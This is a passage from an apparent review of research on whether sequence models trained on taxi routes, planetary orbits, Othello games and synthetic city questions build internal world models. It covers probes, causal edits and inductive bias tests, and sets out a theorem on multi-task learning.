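- The researchers inserted an intersection's code, fed the model a turn, and recorded which of the 4,516 codes grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

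The second test needs no trained probe, so it is better evidence that the network itself works out where a turn leads.

The model also tracks its position along the route, mostly by updating positions it has already computed rather than recounting the turns at every step. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing position information from earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Removing the codes for the earlier turns reduced it only to 99.0%.

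### The goal compass

Knowing the streets is enough to make legal turns, but reaching a destination takes more than that. Beckmann and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state, which they call a goal compass, where the angle corresponds to the direction of the destination with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice at every move, the taxi traveled in that direction, also with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves.

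For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass reduced the share of rides that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of the turns remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size made no difference.

Random walks can teach a model to head for a goal because each sequence includes the place where the walk ended, and turns towards that place are somewhat more likely. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a simpler case, random walks on a grid that must reach a fixed point after a set number of steps. The best possible prediction in this case depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time left. Next-token training on such walks should therefore favour a model that tracks where the target is relative to the walker.

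### How a correct map produces wrong turns

The model uses superposition to fit more than 4,500 intersection codes into a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the codes. Because there are more codes than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles to each other. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let *u* be the code of the true intersection and *v* another code, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Suppose the model writes the true position with strength *a*, and the hidden state also contains some noise *n*. The readings along the two codes are

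true intersection: a + n·u

wrong intersection: a cos θ + n·v

The wrong intersection has the higher reading when n·v − n·u is greater than a(1 − cos θ). At 48 degrees, 1 − cos θ is about one third, so this difference in noise only has to exceed about a third of the signal's strength, a. When the signal is weaker, a smaller difference is enough.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens sharply when a ride is already long but the destination is far away, a situation that training almost never includes. The random pairs used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. States with at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% in the reconstruction test. In that test, they accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

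The illegal moves had several causes. In about a quarter of cases, an overlapping code became stronger than the true one. In another quarter, the true code was still the strongest, but other active codes raised the probability of turns that were legal only elsewhere. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the code for an unrelated intersection dominated, and in 16%, the disturbance coincided with a signal to abandon the ride. Clearing the noise from the position codes removed between 63% and 90% of the probability on illegal moves, depending on the type of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise could also cause illegal moves in rides that were otherwise legal, so the evidence for this explanation isn't only correlational.

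### Similar corners have similar codes

When the model mistakes an intersection for one with a similar code, its next move is usually still legal because both intersections allow the same turns. Intersections fall into 104 groups according to the set of turns they allow, and 91% of the codes are closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*, where an affordance is something a place allows one to do.

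The model's position is still wrong, however, and a later turn could expose the error. The model can use its running record of earlier positions to find the right place again, and it did so within five moves after 68% of slips. The mistakes that ended in illegal moves involved codes further from the true one, for intersections that shared fewer turns with the true intersection.

Affordance packing resembles next-token coarsening, except that the model keeps the grouped states close together instead of merging them. The grouping also develops first. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training. After 1,500 of 300,000 steps, it had the full set of legal turns right for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections met the 90% decoding standard. By the end, both figures were about 99%. Early in training, a probe would therefore have found that the model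 distinguished types of intersection but few individual intersections.

### Supplying the correct position

If the map is sound and the errors come from locating the taxi on it, the compression score needs a new explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, both routes ended with a hidden state that decoded to the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, when the continuations reached the same difficult situations as in the map test.

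They then kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.983 when the destination was at most 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was at least 61 moves away, although the shared intersection decoded correctly in both cases. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to recognize that two routes lead to the same place. A high score can also mislead. After 200 steps of training, the smaller model scored 0.404 on compression, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. It apparently scored that high because it accepted the same wrong turns after both routes.

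The researchers tested the diagnosis most directly by trying to repair the model. After every move, they added the code for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11, and they repeated all three tests with this change. For the detour test, they used the hardest version, which forces the least likely legal turn 75% of the time. The unaided model did somewhat better in their runs than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues had measured.

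| Test | Unaided | With the correct position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move, random pairs | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The later layers can evidently turn a clear position into correct moves, since the edit changed nothing else about the map. But the repair gave the model its position, which it had trouble tracking and which the researchers got by following the moves on the real map. Even with this help, more than a quarter of the detour rides and almost a third of the compression pairs still failed. Poor localization is clearly part of the problem, but the repair leaves many failures unexplained. Some of them may come from poor planning. In a separate run of the detour test, about one in ten unaided rides had no illegal moves but ended in the wrong place.

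### Models trained on shortest paths

The defence applies only to the random-walk model. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two models, only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy shortest-path model met the 90% decoding standard. The street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively, and both models completed almost no rides in the detour test. Both still had a working goal compass, with errors of about 25 degrees, so they can head the right way without a reliable internal representation of their position.

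This seems to conflict with the original linear probe's 91% score on the shortest-path model. A side experiment by Beckmann and colleagues helps explain this. In that model, a trained probe identified the position with 92.3% accuracy, while comparison with the averages reached 53.9%. But when they edited the position along the probe's directions, the model made the intended move in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% along the averages and 2.5% with no edit. The probe found information that was present, but it was a poorer guide than the averages to what the model acts on. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right to distrust the high probe score for this model.

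The amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because the noisy shortest-path model trained on about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, and the random-walk model on only 4.7 billion. A more likely cause is what a model has to learn to predict each kind of route. On a shortest path, the origin and destination largely determine the turns, and the taxi never has to recover from a bad one. After a random walk, only the current position determines which turns are legal.

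Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same split on 16-cell grids whose cells were given new random names in every sequence. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to produce shortest paths after seeing a walk through the grid. The researchers erased the hidden states of all past direction tokens at different layers. From layer 8 of 12 onwards, erasing them no longer harmed the random-walk model's ability to complete a loop, so by then it had combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path models depended on the direction tokens through all their layers. Further training with random walks as context helped one of them handle new grids, but it still depended on the directions in the same way.

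This matters for models trained on real data, because taxi drivers and championship players usually have a goal. But the rule doesn't always hold, since Karvonen's chess model learned a usable representation of the board from ordinary human games.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

The training objective also makes a difference. A standard transformer has no particular reason to gather everything it needs into its latest hidden state, since it can always look back at earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reason. While the transformer learns to predict the next token, a small second network learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token alone:

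ĥ_(t+1) = p(h_t, x_(t+1))

Training penalizes the difference between this prediction and the actual h_(t+1), and the penalty affects both the transformer and the small network. On the five-cell line, a final hidden state that merged cells 2 and 3 would increase this penalty, because the merged state and the token "left" wouldn't be enough to determine whether the agent had reached the end of the line. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the hidden state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to future tokens. The small network is no longer needed after training.

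They trained models on the Manhattan random walks with and without the extra objective. The objective raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. It also cut the effective number of dimensions in the final hidden state from 160 to 53, and the false streets in the reconstructed map became sparse and mostly local. These scores aren't comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues, because the models were narrower, trained for six passes over the data instead of one, and were tested on destinations at most 50 moves away.

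Part of the gain may come from training a model to look further ahead, whatever the method. A model trained to predict several future tokens at once also completed 95% of the detour rides, although its compression was 0.64. A model trained with another variant of multi-token prediction had a compression of only 0.32 and still completed 87%, slightly more than the standard model. This is further evidence that compression doesn't measure how well a model handles unexpected detours.

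Beckmann and colleagues remeasured the models with and without next-latent prediction, using their own methods. The two models' compression scores were closer this time, at 0.556 and 0.523, but the street probe improved from 81.9% without the extra objective to 94.8% with it. This improvement is expected, because a street links one position and a turn to the next position. Under the map test's conditions, the model with the extra objective also lost track of its position less than half as often, in 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%.

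### Which reading is right

The two groups partly mean different things when they say a model has the map. For Vafa and colleagues, a model recovers the world if it accepts exactly the sequences that the world allows. All three taxi models fail that test, regardless of what is found inside them. Beckmann and colleagues look for internal states that correspond to intersections and streets and that affect the model's moves. This is close to Li and colleagues' definition of a causal world model.

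The factual disagreement is about why the random-walk model fails, and the later evidence on that question is stronger. Editing the model's internal representation of its position changes its moves as the real map implies. That representation is correct at the point where compression tests begin, and strengthening it prevents many of the errors. The earlier comparison with randomly relabelled turns ruled out only random mistakes. Interference between overlapping codes is systematic, so it could well produce a tangled map from an accurate one. The original verdict still looks right for the two models trained on shortest paths, and for anyone who needs directions from any of these models, the failed detours matter more than their cause.

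Most of these experiments test the model on what it was trained to produce, a plausible next turn. An experiment by Beckmann and colleagues comes closer to testing a new use. They found a direction in the hidden state that controls how much the random-walk model wanders. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, editing the state along this direction shortened the average route from 3.7 times the shortest path to 1.3 times, and 89% of rides still ended at the destination. The model can therefore produce fairly direct routes after training on aimless ones, but only when a researcher intervenes. Because Manhattan is mostly a grid, information about the direction of the destination and which turns are legal might be enough to produce these routes, without any search of the map.

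The intersection codes also contain geographic information that is not stated in the training sequences. A linear readout fitted on some intersections predicts the latitude and longitude of others with an R² of 0.988 (1 would be perfect), compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. The model could in principle use these coordinates to work out the straight-line distance between two intersections. But Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses them for anything, and it cannot state a distance with its vocabulary of intersections and turns.

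## Planetary orbits and Othello boards: training a model on a new question

A model trained on planetary orbits never has to output the force on a planet, and a model trained on Othello moves never has to output which player has more discs. In the 2025 paper that introduced the five-cell line, Vafa and colleagues generalized the new-task test to measure how readily such models learn to give these new outputs. They call the procedure an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it uses only the answers a model gives after fine-tuning, not its hidden states.

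### How the inductive bias probe works

When the world has finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1. On the line, cell 2 might get 1 and cell 3 might get 0.
2. Choose 100 sequences, label each according to the state it leads to, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Record that copy's answers for sequences it was not fine-tuned on.
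4. Start again with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

If a state's label never appeared among the examples, there is no correct answer for it, so accuracy would be the wrong measure. Vafa and colleagues instead compare the answers to pairs of sequences. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m_D(x) for the answer of the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs:

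R-IB = share of answers with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), among pairs where φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − share of answers with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), among pairs where φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, and D-IB is high if its answers for different states are unrelated.

Take four walks on the line. The first two end in cell 2 and the last two in cell 3. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies give these answers:

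| Labels of cells 2 and 3 | right | stay, right | right, right | right, right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers agree in seven of the eight comparisons between walks to the same cell (two per row), so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. They agree in 10 of the 16 comparisons between walks to different cells, so D-IB is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. A model that extrapolated perfectly from the cell would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two different cells get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect on both.

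Neither score is enough alone. A model that merged cells 2 and 3 would give all four walks the same answer, so it would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. A model whose answer to every walk was a coin toss would look perfect on D-IB but do no better than chance on R-IB.

### Orbits without forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which served as tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays still.

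Kepler could predict orbits in the 17th century by describing them as ellipses, without an account of what causes them. Newton's mechanics derives the same ellipses from masses, positions and velocities, and it also answers other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned only to predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had also learned the force law that explains them, as Newton did.

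The researchers first ran a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous states. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. As a reference, they used an oracle, a simple predictor that received the true state. For many pairs of trajectories, they compared the distance between the transformer's answers with the distance between the oracle's. If the transformer had extrapolated from the state, its answers would have been close together wherever the oracle's were. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

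They next fine-tuned the model on forces directly. For the eight planets of our solar system, they labelled 1% of the points on each orbit with the true force and had the model predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states was accurate, so the labels were enough for a predictor that had the state in a convenient form. They may not have been enough for a network that encoded the same state in a way that was harder to use.

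To see what law the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of systems, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

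Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they infer that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. All five samples were random points from one test set, with predictions from one fine-tuned model, so all five formulas were fitted to the same function. When no short formula fits a function well, a search can easily return a different bad fit for each random sample. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model switches between laws, though it is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

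Another possible objection is that an orbit doesn't reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier star. The experiments largely allow for this. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, and in the larger test they included two labelled forces from every test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the visible motion. It did no better on the inductive bias probe, and the fitted formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still the wrong law.

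### The same test on general-purpose models

In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and the models had to predict the remaining values. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but they called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the answers were poor.

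Newton's law certainly appeared many times in these models' training data, and they could state it if asked, so their failure can't mean that they lacked it. They failed either to recognize that it applied or to carry out the arithmetic over hundreds of points. Similarly, the orbit model's poor answers don't show that the force is missing from its hidden states.

### Changes in training that brought out the force

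In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three reasons why the orbit model had not learned forces, all in the way it was trained.

The first is the use of bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so a network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published orbit model and found that a linear readout of its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Along the best directions, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate positions can't compute accurate distances, so it can't compute forces either.

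In a simpler experiment on points moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins thus requires slightly more than twice the data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes predictions coarser. The other solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

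Continuous coordinates cause the second problem. When the model continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

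These two changes produced accurate orbits but still no precise representation of force. The third change was to cut the number of past positions that the model could see from 100 to 2. It helps to write out what a prediction from two positions involves. If a planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position would be the current one plus the last step. Gravity bends the path, which adds a correction:

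next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a model given only two positions needs something equivalent to the force for every prediction. A model given 100 positions can instead infer which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it.

Linear probes matched this account closely. The table gives approximate R² values, in each case for the best place in the network.

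| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network had to learn that gravity points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. But limiting it to two positions built in the fact that the law relates acceleration to the current position, which is a large part of what Newton had to discover. A developer who didn't know this would have no reason to choose the limit. Models that saw more positions made more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the models that relied on ellipses.

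The worlds were also simpler than the original ones, because every orbit had a single planet and the sun's mass never changed. The force per unit of the planet's mass therefore depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which showed that the force can be decoded. They did not fine-tune the models to output the force or edit its representation to see whether the predictions changed. Their result fits what Nanda and colleagues found in Othello, where the model represents the board in the terms that its prediction task uses. When Liu and colleagues changed what the prediction task required, the representation changed too.

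Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated the fine-tuning on forces. They kept the bins and the long view of the past, and trained new transformers of about the same size as the original on orbits of a single planet. Some of the models predicted a planet's movement relative to its star instead of its absolute position. Some were also trained to predict how a planet's hidden state changes from one moment to the next. They then gave each model 25 labelled forces per orbit and tested it on 424 other points of the same orbits.

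The direction of the predicted forces was scored by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random directions. The average was 0.337 for a model with plain next-token training, 0.373 with relative coordinates, and 0.544 with relative coordinates and the extra objective. The last model beat the plain one on 13 of 16 orbits. The sizes of its forces were less convincing, and by one way of averaging the errors it did worse than the plain model. These force results come from a single training run of each model, so the ranking could change with another run.

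A second measurement is more informative than the ranking. Christou and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained only a linear readout for acceleration, which failed almost completely. On a scale where always answering zero would score 1, its error was 0.987 for the model with relative coordinates and 0.994 for the model that also had the extra objective. The extra objective thus made forces easier to learn by fine-tuning, but no easier to read linearly from the hidden states. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because the readout was tested on entirely new systems while the fine-tuned models had seen some forces from the same orbits. Even so, they give little reason to treat success at fine-tuning as a measure of what a model already represents.

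### Othello scores against untrained networks

Vafa and colleagues also ran the inductive bias probe on the line and on Othello. They used transformers and four kinds of recurrent network: a simple RNN, an LSTM, which has a gated memory, and the more recent Mamba and Mamba-2. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an untrained copy of each network.

On the five-cell line, learning to predict moves raised R-IB for every network. The LSTM scored highest, with an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921, and the transformer scored lowest, with an R-IB of 0.483 and a D-IB of 0.677. The transformer's D-IB was higher without training, at 0.742. The transformer may have scored lowest because, unlike a recurrent network, it can count the moves again instead of storing the exact cell.

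In randomly chosen Othello games, two sequences almost never lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by checking which moves had occurred. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers chose one board that many ten-move openings lead to, and tested the networks on 210 of those openings and the partial games within them. The scores therefore cover only the first ten moves of the game.

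| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The transformer was trained on 20 million games, and 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. But training left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. By D-IB, it used the board less than a network with random weights did. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of these models uses the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

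The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853 and its R-IB fell to 0.578. With 10 examples, its D-IB was 0.363 and its R-IB was 0.862. More examples made the model treat more inputs as different, whether or not they led to the same board.

### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models extrapolate from the next-token coarsening rather than the board itself. This coarsening treats boards as the same if they allow the same moves. To test this, they split D-IB by whether two different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves, so it was more likely to give two boards the same answer if they allowed the same moves. All five networks showed this difference.

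They also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but even then their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The models had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves but got other discs wrong.

This is the best evidence so far that next-token training can affect what a model learns later. However, it doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the discs that are irrelevant to the next move. Boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to have more discs in common, which might be why a model treats them alike. A model could also store these boards as distinct but similar codes, as the taxi model does with intersections in affordance packing, and a few examples might not be enough for it to learn to tell them apart. Linear probes recover nearly every square correctly from Othello-GPT's hidden states,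 and most squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so that model almost certainly hasn't discarded the irrelevant ones.

### Three questions about the board

The random labels are artificial, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions that a person might ask about a game. For these they used ordinary game transcripts, with a correct answer after every move. The results for the transformer were these:

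| Question | No earlier training | Trained on moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or more white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The transformer could thus learn to answer all three questions, and training on moves helped a great deal, cutting its error rate on the first from 24.6% to 4.4%. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the model has learned nothing useful for answering questions about the board. The other four networks also did better on every question when they had first learned to predict moves.

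Vafa and colleagues nevertheless present these results as support for the inductive bias probe. They combine the two scores into a single ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report that it correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. The correlations are negative when calculated from their published scores for all ten networks, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the questions. The untrained RNN has an extreme ratio, but the correlations stay negative without it.

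One explanation is that the random labels penalize a model for treating similar boards alike. Each board gets its label independently, so a model scores well on D-IB only if it treats two boards that differ by a single disc as no more alike than any other two. Suppose a model represents the board perfectly, with a separate direction in its hidden state for each square. Boards that differ by one disc then have similar hidden states, so after fine-tuning on a few examples the model will tend to give them the same answer, which lowers its D-IB. The same tendency helps the model decide who has more discs, because changing one disc seldom changes the answer. A model could therefore have a low D-IB either because its representation of the board is well organized or because it has no such representation.

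R-IB is less open to this objection, since a model that extrapolated only from the board would give the same answer for identical boards, however it organized them. The transformer's score of 0.703 suggests that it also used something else, such as the order of the moves. Its hidden state contains traces of that order as well as the board, and the network can't learn from 100 random labels which of the two to ignore.

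### Counting discs from outside the model

If the internal board is as accurate as the probes indicate, finding out who has more discs takes very little computation. The argument below is derived from the published form of the board code, not from a reported experiment.

For square s, let m_s be +1 if the disc is "mine" (owned by the player about to move), −1 if it is "yours" and 0 if the square is empty. Suppose that a linear readout recovers this value from the hidden state h:

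m_s ≈ w_s · h + b_s

Adding up all 64 squares gives the lead of the player about to move:

L = Σ m_s ≈ (Σ w_s) · h + Σ b_s

This is again a single weighted sum of the hidden state, since the 64 directions add up to one. To answer the question in terms of black and white, one also needs to know whose turn it is. As before, let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Black's lead is then p × L. A linear readout can't multiply two quantities, but because L always lies between −64 and 64, the product can be written another way:

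Black's lead = |L + 64p| − 64

A network layer can compute the absolute value with two units, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. For example, if White is to move and leads Black 14 discs to 11, then L is 3 and p is −1. The formula gives |3 − 64| − 64 = −3, so Black is three discs behind.

Someone with trained probes could work out which player has more discs without fine-tuning the model, using the game record to tell whose turn it is. At 99.6% accuracy, the probes misread about one square on every four boards, and mistaking one disc's owner changes the lead by only two. The answer would therefore usually be right except in close positions. Classifying each square and then counting would be safer than summing 64 continuous readings, because small errors in the readings could add up.

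The same derivation shows why a model might not learn the answer from a few examples. The transformer's hidden state has 768 numbers, and 100 yes-or-no labels are far too few to determine one direction in that space. The direction Σ w_s would be easy to find only if the model already used it for something, and choosing legal moves never requires the total. The outsider has an advantage because researchers had already trained the probes on many boards with all 64 squares labelled.

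The transformer that reached 95.6% may have learned a shortcut to this sum, or it may have used another method, such as estimating the number of flips from the list of moves. Editing the fine-tuned model's internal board could distinguish between these possibilities. In a close position, one could change the owner of a single disc that has no effect on the legal moves. If the model's answer about the majority changed accordingly, its new skill would depend on the board it had built to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues did not make such edits, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of earlier training comes from the board itself.

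## Artificial cities: whether a new place learned through one task can be used in others

The Othello and orbit experiments tested models on new questions about a familiar kind of world. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, instead kept the questions the same and introduced new places. Park trained small transformers on several kinds of question about cities, then used only one kind to teach them about cities they had never seen. If all of a model's answers draw on a single internal map, the model should then be able to answer the other kinds of question about the new cities too.

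### Seven questions about one map

Park's world has 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, laid out on a flat map by longitude and latitude. Each city has a random number for a name. Each line of training data is a question with its answer, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which the models read character by character. The models never receive coordinates, so everything they learn about geography has to come from answers like this one.

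There are seven tasks. The last column of the table lists changes to the map that would leave every answer the same.

| Task | Question | Map changes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | The same, and enlarging |
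| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Any stretching that preserves area |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Shifting, enlarging |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area spanned by others? | Any uniform stretching or slanting |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | Any uniform stretching or slanting |

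A linear probe can undo all of these changes because it can stretch, rotate and shift its input. With enough questions, each task therefore gives at least a good approximation of the map that a linear probe would be trained to recover.

Park first trained a separate model on each task, with six layers and a hidden state of 128 numbers. For every task except crossing, a linear probe could eventually read the coordinates almost perfectly. But the hidden states were arranged quite differently across tasks, with distance producing thread-like strands of cities, angle a two-dimensional sheet, and compass separate clusters. Park notes that a linear probe finds only what one looks for, and these models differed mostly in directions the probe does not use.

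To compare two models, Park used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one makes a table of the inner products between the vectors for every pair of cities, which records how similar the model's codes for those cities are. With K and L as the two tables after centring,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that both models have the same pattern of similarities, even if one hidden state is a rotated or enlarged version of the other.

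Between models trained on different single tasks, CKA at layer 5 was as low as 0.48, and models trained on distance were the least similar to the others. Among the two-task models Park compared, CKA was always above 0.84. Shared tasks don't fully explain this, because even for models with no task in common, the average in layers 4 to 6 levelled off at about 0.85, with little change from two tasks to three.

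In a model trained on all seven tasks, plotting the city codes along the directions in which they vary most shows a recognizable world map, so no probe is needed to find it. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a shorter account of these experiments, single-task models also contain the linear map, but training on more tasks makes it larger until it dominates the hidden state.

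Crossing is the exception among the tasks. A model trained on it alone stays near chance, and its coordinates never become readable. A model does learn crossing when it also trains on any one of the other tasks. Park suspects that the other task provides coordinates that crossing can then use. If so, a representation built for one question helps with another, although the model was practising both at the time. Training on several tasks might also help a network get past a point where learning stalls, which other researchers have observed.

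Park presents the growing similarity as partial support for an idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), that the more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. The support is partial because all of Park's models use the same architecture and the same kind of data.

### Do models represent only what they need?

Coordinates help with all seven tasks, so perhaps a network represents exactly what its predictions require. In 2026 an independent researcher used this guess to predict the results of an experiment, and published those predictions before training the models. The study was small and used toy models of at most 13 million parameters.

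The next step through a maze depends on the current cell and the goal, so the researcher predicted that a maze model would not keep track of the starting cell. The researcher also predicted that a model trained on web-server logs would not keep a running count of large responses. Both predictions were wrong. They required probes on the trained models to beat probes on untrained networks by at most 0.10, but the margins were 0.15 for the starting cell and, after correcting for position in the log, 0.22 for the count.

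The maze result is the weaker of the two. The probe was right only about 20% of the time, and since the starting cell appears in the input, the network may just have copied it. A running count can't be copied this way. Neither result shows that the models use the extra information, but both make it harder to argue that a model must lack any fact its training task didn't require.

### A theorem about learning from many tasks

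In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove a theorem about when training on tasks makes a network recover the variables behind its data. They assume that an invertible function generates the data from d hidden variables, each +1 or −1, so the data contain enough information to recover the variables. But many other sets of variables would explain the data equally well, so something else has to favour the true ones. In the theorem, this is a preference for simple solutions.

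To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, in exactly one way. The function's degree is the number of variables in its longest product. For example, the larger of two variables is

max(z₁, z₂) = ½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂,

which has degree 2. A network can answer each task directly from the data, or it can first compute a shared representation and answer from that. Its total cost is the sum of the degrees of all its parts, and the theorem assumes that training finds the cheapest solution.

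With only one task, using a representation never takes fewer resources than answering directly, so nothing favours a world model. With many tasks, the network needs to build the representation only once and can use fewer resources on every task. The shared representation takes fewer resources overall when these savings add up to more than d².

That doesn't settle which representation the network learns. If the tasks were a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every invertible recoding of the hidden variables would score equally well on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore give simple tasks extra weight. They pick a maximum degree at random, with some chance of every value from 1 to d, and then pick a random task of at most that degree. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the best-scoring representation consists of the true hidden variables, though their order and signs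 may differ.

The proof relies on having some tasks of degree 1, where the answer simply is one of the hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues show why with three variables and the recoding

z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃.

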